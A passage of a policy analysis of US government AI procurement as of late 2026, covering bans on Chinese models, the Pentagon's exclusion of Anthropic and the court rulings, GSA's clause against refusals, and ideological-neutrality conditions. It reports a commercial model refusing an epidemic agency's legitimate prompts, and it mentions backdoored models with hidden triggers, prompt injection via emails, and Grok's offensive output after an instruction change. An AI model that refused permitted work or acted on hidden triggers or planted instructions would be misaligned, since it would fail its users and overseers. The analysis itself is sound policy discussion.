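This effect would depend on how many products a company wants to maintain. Anysphere, for example, built its flagship model for programmers on a Moonshot model. If the FIREWALL Act passed, Anysphere could switch to another base model for everyone, maintain a second version for the government, or forgo federal sales. A company with few federal customers would probably give them up, and one with many might switch for everyone.

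The FIREWALL Act, as Zhou describes it, covers what agencies use and buy, and would leave a contractor free to use a Chinese model for its own internal work. An earlier law aimed at Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers reaches further. Since August 2020, it has generally barred agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment as a substantial part of any system, even outside their federal work. A similar rule for AI would make every contractor check its own internal tools.

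Exclusion would leave agencies with somewhat weaker models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that, on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. An agency that had to use an American open-weight model would therefore be about three months behind the best open-weight model. This would matter little for summarising accident reports, but it could matter more for work that needs the strongest available model, such as finding flaws in software.

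The safety benefit of excluding Chinese models is less clear. It would reduce the risk that an agency uses a model a hostile government has tampered with. But it would give the agency no evidence about the American replacement, and a developer could qualify just by being American. A rule that admitted any model with a documented history and good test results would give developers a reason to document and test their models. Agencies worried about Chinese influence could combine such a rule with a ban on Chinese models.

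### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

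The companies agreed to the accord without a sale, so unlike a purchasing rule, it can affect them directly even when they publish a model for free. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all released open-weight models.

But the accord is harder to enforce than a contract. A company that misses the December deadline loses no payment, and an agency has no contractual right to see the auditor's findings. The accord also leaves out the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models, as well as non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must hire auditors before they know what the standards will require.

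GSA could make part of the accord enforceable by requiring bidders to say whether an outside auditor has examined the developer's safety controls and to supply the results. A knowingly false answer could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. Developers that do not sell to the government could still ignore this requirement.

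## Can purchasing rules also reduce safety?

A government that buys enough to get better documentation from a developer can also use its purchases to get a safeguard removed. In early 2026, the Defense Department wanted fewer limits on how it could use AI. It excluded Anthropic, one of its suppliers, after the company refused to drop its last two limits.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

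US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive hacking operations, but they always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not see the defence department's prompts.

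In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them.

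The department mainly argued that military decisions belong to the government, not its suppliers. Officials also feared that a supplier with its own limits might cut them off during an operation. They said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic told them the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. They also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told them before the exclusion that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department on similar grounds, stressing the uncertainty created when a critical AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

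The department's worry about having to phone a company in the middle of an operation is reasonable and would justify choosing another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude. But Hegseth went much further. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. These threats conflicted, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

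Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Within days, GSA removed Claude from USAi, the personnel office blocked it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access.

Before March 2026, the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain risk from Anthropic. It had granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had FedRAMP authorization at the high level.

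### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged him in two courts.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered, as the court read the law | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
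| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She relied partly on technical evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model the department has installed, and that the installed copy does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A senior official had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also blocked the president's government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

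The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour "with noble intentions" but held that the company's actions were what mattered. The majority thought a fixed copy would not solve the problem, because the department has to keep upgrading and Anthropic trains each new version. It found no link between the department's action and Anthropic's views on AI policy, because the department had acted over a refused contract term.

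Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not think the word applied to a company that states its limits openly and keeps to them.

The majority is right on the technical point that a developer could train a new version to fail in rare situations, and that no known test can rule this out. But this is true of every developer, including those that accept "any lawful use", so it is a better argument for testing all models carefully than for excluding one. With open weights, nobody could withdraw the department's copy, but the next version would still come from the developer, so part of the risk would remain.

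The 2018 designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018.

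The administration has not been consistent about the risk. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's newer model Mythos, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited. In September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion despite comments by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

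### What the exclusion could teach other suppliers

OMB and GSA want suppliers to disclose what their models do badly. Anthropic told the department that its model was not reliable enough for a particular use, and wanted to keep a contract term reflecting that. If suppliers conclude that they could lose all their defence work by taking such a position, some may say less about their models' limits. Henderson expected whoever replaced Anthropic to face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. Four technology trade groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities.

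No evidence yet shows that another supplier has kept quiet or dropped a safeguard because of the case. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised its concerns, but the others may not have had those concerns.

The best protection is to require public reasons before an exclusion. The official would have to name the risk, present the evidence, explain why a less intrusive measure would not work and let the company answer. Section 3252 already requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Judge Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the department had considered, and the obvious one was to stop buying Claude. The government's entire written case was a four-page memo, dated after the two public announcements.

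Some evidence is secret and some threats are urgent, so the government could publish a summary without the secret parts and suspend a product briefly while the company responds. The 2018 law requires less, at least as the appeals court applied it. The court treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had a chance to respond later in March.

Publishing reasons would not settle whether the military should use AI for these two purposes at all. The Cato Institute argues that Congress should decide this, and *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (Raul, 2026) also calls for legislation. Raul had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but the case for legislation does not depend on siding with the company. A statute would bind the department whichever supplier it used. It would matter most for open-weight models, because a developer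 that gives its weights away cannot see how an agency uses them or cut off access.

### "Any lawful purpose" for civilian agencies

Three days after Hegseth signed the designation, GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, with similar terms for the agencies that buy through its contracts. The draft would have required the contractor to give the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

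A chatbot may refuse a request because of the model's training, filters and instructions that the host adds, or a usage policy that the customer signs. GSA's draft seems to have overridden the host's filters and instructions and the usage policy, but left the training alone. For example, a security planner at the Ferry Office might ask how much explosive would sink a car ferry, in order to decide where to put inspectors. If the host's filter blocked the question because of the host's own policy, the draft would have required the host to switch off the filter or make an exception. But the same filter also blocks the question when it comes from an intruder using an employee's stolen password.

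The draft addresses a real problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, even though an agency that fights epidemics needs to ask about dangerous germs. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, which suggests that a narrow exception can solve the problem without a general ban on refusals.

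Such a ban would have been especially bad for the safety of open-weight models. CAISI found in tests that GLM-5.2's trained refusals were patchy, and anyone who has the weights can weaken them further, which leaves the host's own filters as the main safeguard. The draft was also inconsistent, because it told contractors to report changes that weakened guardrails, so a host that switched off a filter to comply with the ban might have had to report the change.

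Suppliers objected strongly to the draft, and Crowell & Moring called the licence "sweeping". In June, GSA issued a revised draft that limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract or order and to the product's commercially available features. It also dropped the ban on refusals. An agency with an unusual need could still negotiate for such a ban, and the supplier would know what it was agreeing to. GSA's change did not affect Hegseth's instruction for defence contracts.

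### Conditions on ideological content

President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" set two principles for language models. The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires it to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

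Supporters of the order can point to real failures. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's pictures of people after it had drawn historical figures, including Vikings and popes, with the wrong race or sex. A government that serves people of every political view has good reason to avoid a model that quietly favours one of them. The truthfulness principle also helps safety. If an accident report does not establish why a ferry hit the pier, the Ferry Office needs a summary that says the cause is unknown. The order also lets developers build in a judgement if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it.

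Critics doubt that the neutrality principle is neutral. The only example of a dogma that the order names comes from one side of American politics. *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that the administration wants a tool that serves its own ideology, and notes that the data behind AI systems contains documented bias against specific groups.

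A vague rule could also make models less accurate. Suppose the Office asks whether passengers in wheelchairs are hurt more often on its boarding ramps. This is a factual question about safety, but a supplier worried about breaking the rule might train its model to avoid anything that resembles DEI. No one has shown that a supplier has done this.

Adjusting a model's politics can have side effects as well. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts after its developer, xAI, had instructed it, among other things, not to be afraid to offend the politically correct. Trump's order played no part, since he signed it two weeks later, but the episode shows that a small instruction about tone can weaken seemingly unrelated safeguards.

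The conditions also take up testing effort. The Energy Department's clause requires yearly bias tests, but none of the main federal AI rules specifies a test for whether a model obeys instructions hidden in an email. For an office that summarises accident reports, hidden instructions are probably a greater danger than bias.

GSA softened its version in stages. In June it dropped the reference to DEI, capped the decommissioning costs a contractor could owe, and required the government to explain its complaint and allow time for a fix before ending the contract. The final clause set the cap at 25% of the order's value. The required effort barely changed, from "commercial efforts" in March to "reasonable efforts". Agencies can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and the president's order still contains the DEI example.

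An independent standard would answer much of the criticism. A body outside the White House could publish a set of prompt pairs like those in OMB's memorandum and have people of different parties rate the answers. Both parties should be able to accept the standard even when the other holds office. NIST could write it, but NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used NIST's DeepSeek results to attack foreign AI. Publishing the method would matter more than which body writes the standard, because outsiders could then rerun the test. With an open-weight model, they could run it on the exact file the agency uses.

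### What the next memorandum can undo

The White House can replace its own purchasing memoranda at any time. The Biden administration's memorandum on buying AI began to apply to new solicitations in late March 2025, and OMB replaced it on 3 April. The rule on attestations for secure software was fully in force for only about 16 months.

Suppliers can't plan far ahead under such rules. GSA's March draft would also have required contractors, on request, to carry out "to the maximum extent possible" any OMB directive on AI systems issued during the contract. A company could have agreed to neutrality tests and later had to follow a directive with different priorities. A company that expects a safety rule to disappear probably has less reason to hire testers or build tools for it, though no study has measured this effect.

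Sudden changes can also disrupt agencies' work. After the president's post about Anthropic, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been safer to do this before deciding to drop the product, and to test the replacement on the same work.

The best defence of memoranda is that officials can correct them quickly. GSA fixed much of its March draft in just over three months. If Congress had put the same wording into a statute, companies might have had to follow it for years. AI also changes so quickly that a law with detailed tests would soon be out of date.

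Congress could instead write the lasting duty into law and leave the details to a technical body. It did roughly this with its 2002 law on information security, and the NIST standards that followed have remained in place through several changes of president. For AI, the law could require agencies to know which model they are using and to keep evidence that it suits the task, while NIST or CAISI would decide which tests count.

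A statute does not guarantee good results; agencies still fall short of Section 508, for example. A statute can also be too broad, like the one under which the appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion. Congress could narrow the definition of supply chain risk to require evidence of intent to sabotage, or create a separate, milder power to stop buying an unreliable product without calling its maker a threat.

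### Fewer suppliers or hidden copies

Much of the cost of meeting safety duties is the same for large and small companies. If a clause cost any host $50,000 a year in staff and paperwork, a company with 200 agency customers would spend $250 on each, but a small host with two would spend $25,000. If the duties grow, agencies could be left with a few large suppliers that mostly sell closed models.

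The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Cloud providers reported FedRAMP costs that a small host of open-weight models could hardly afford. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity were among the first AI services through the new process, but many agencies wanted these products, so cost may not explain their lead. Nobody could test ACT's prediction that small developers would stop publishing models, because GSA dropped its June terms. The final clause has been in force for less than two months.

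Dependence on a few suppliers can also reduce safety. FedRAMP's reviewers approved Microsoft's GCC High despite their doubts, mainly because several agencies already relied on it. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

Heavy duties could also lead staff to avoid the purchasing process. An employee can download an open-weight model in an afternoon without placing an order. OMB's exemption for free, open-source licences makes this more tempting, because it spares staff the documents that a purchase requires. The official who authorizes the Office's computers should still learn about the download, but that depends on someone reporting it.

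There appears to be no public count of such downloads in federal agencies. The closest evidence is from cloud services, where most major agencies admitted in 2019 that they did not always use FedRAMP. Poor monitoring was part of the cause, so this does not show how many agencies were avoiding the burden.

Unrecorded models would be harder to find than unauthorized cloud services. When the Department of Homeland Security dropped Claude, its leaders ordered firewall blocks to keep staff from reaching Anthropic's tools. A firewall can block access to a model that runs on someone else's computers, but it would not stop staff from using one already saved on a laptop. If researchers found a hidden trigger in that model, nobody would know to delete the unrecorded copy.

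The remedy is to match the duties to the risk of the use and apply them no matter how the agency got the model. The rules could require a short register entry for every model, giving its name, fingerprint, source and purpose, which would take a few minutes. For summaries that investigators check against the full reports, the Ferry Office would also test the model on the office's old reports. Before letting a model choose which ferries to inspect, the office would need much stronger evidence, including outside security tests. A small host could then sell the summariser without paying for the evidence required for the inspection tool.

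The way staff use a model can become riskier without anyone deciding to change it. Investigators who trust a model's summaries may stop reading the full reports, which turns a low-risk use into a high-risk one. The register should therefore give each entry a review date, when someone asks the staff how they actually use the model.
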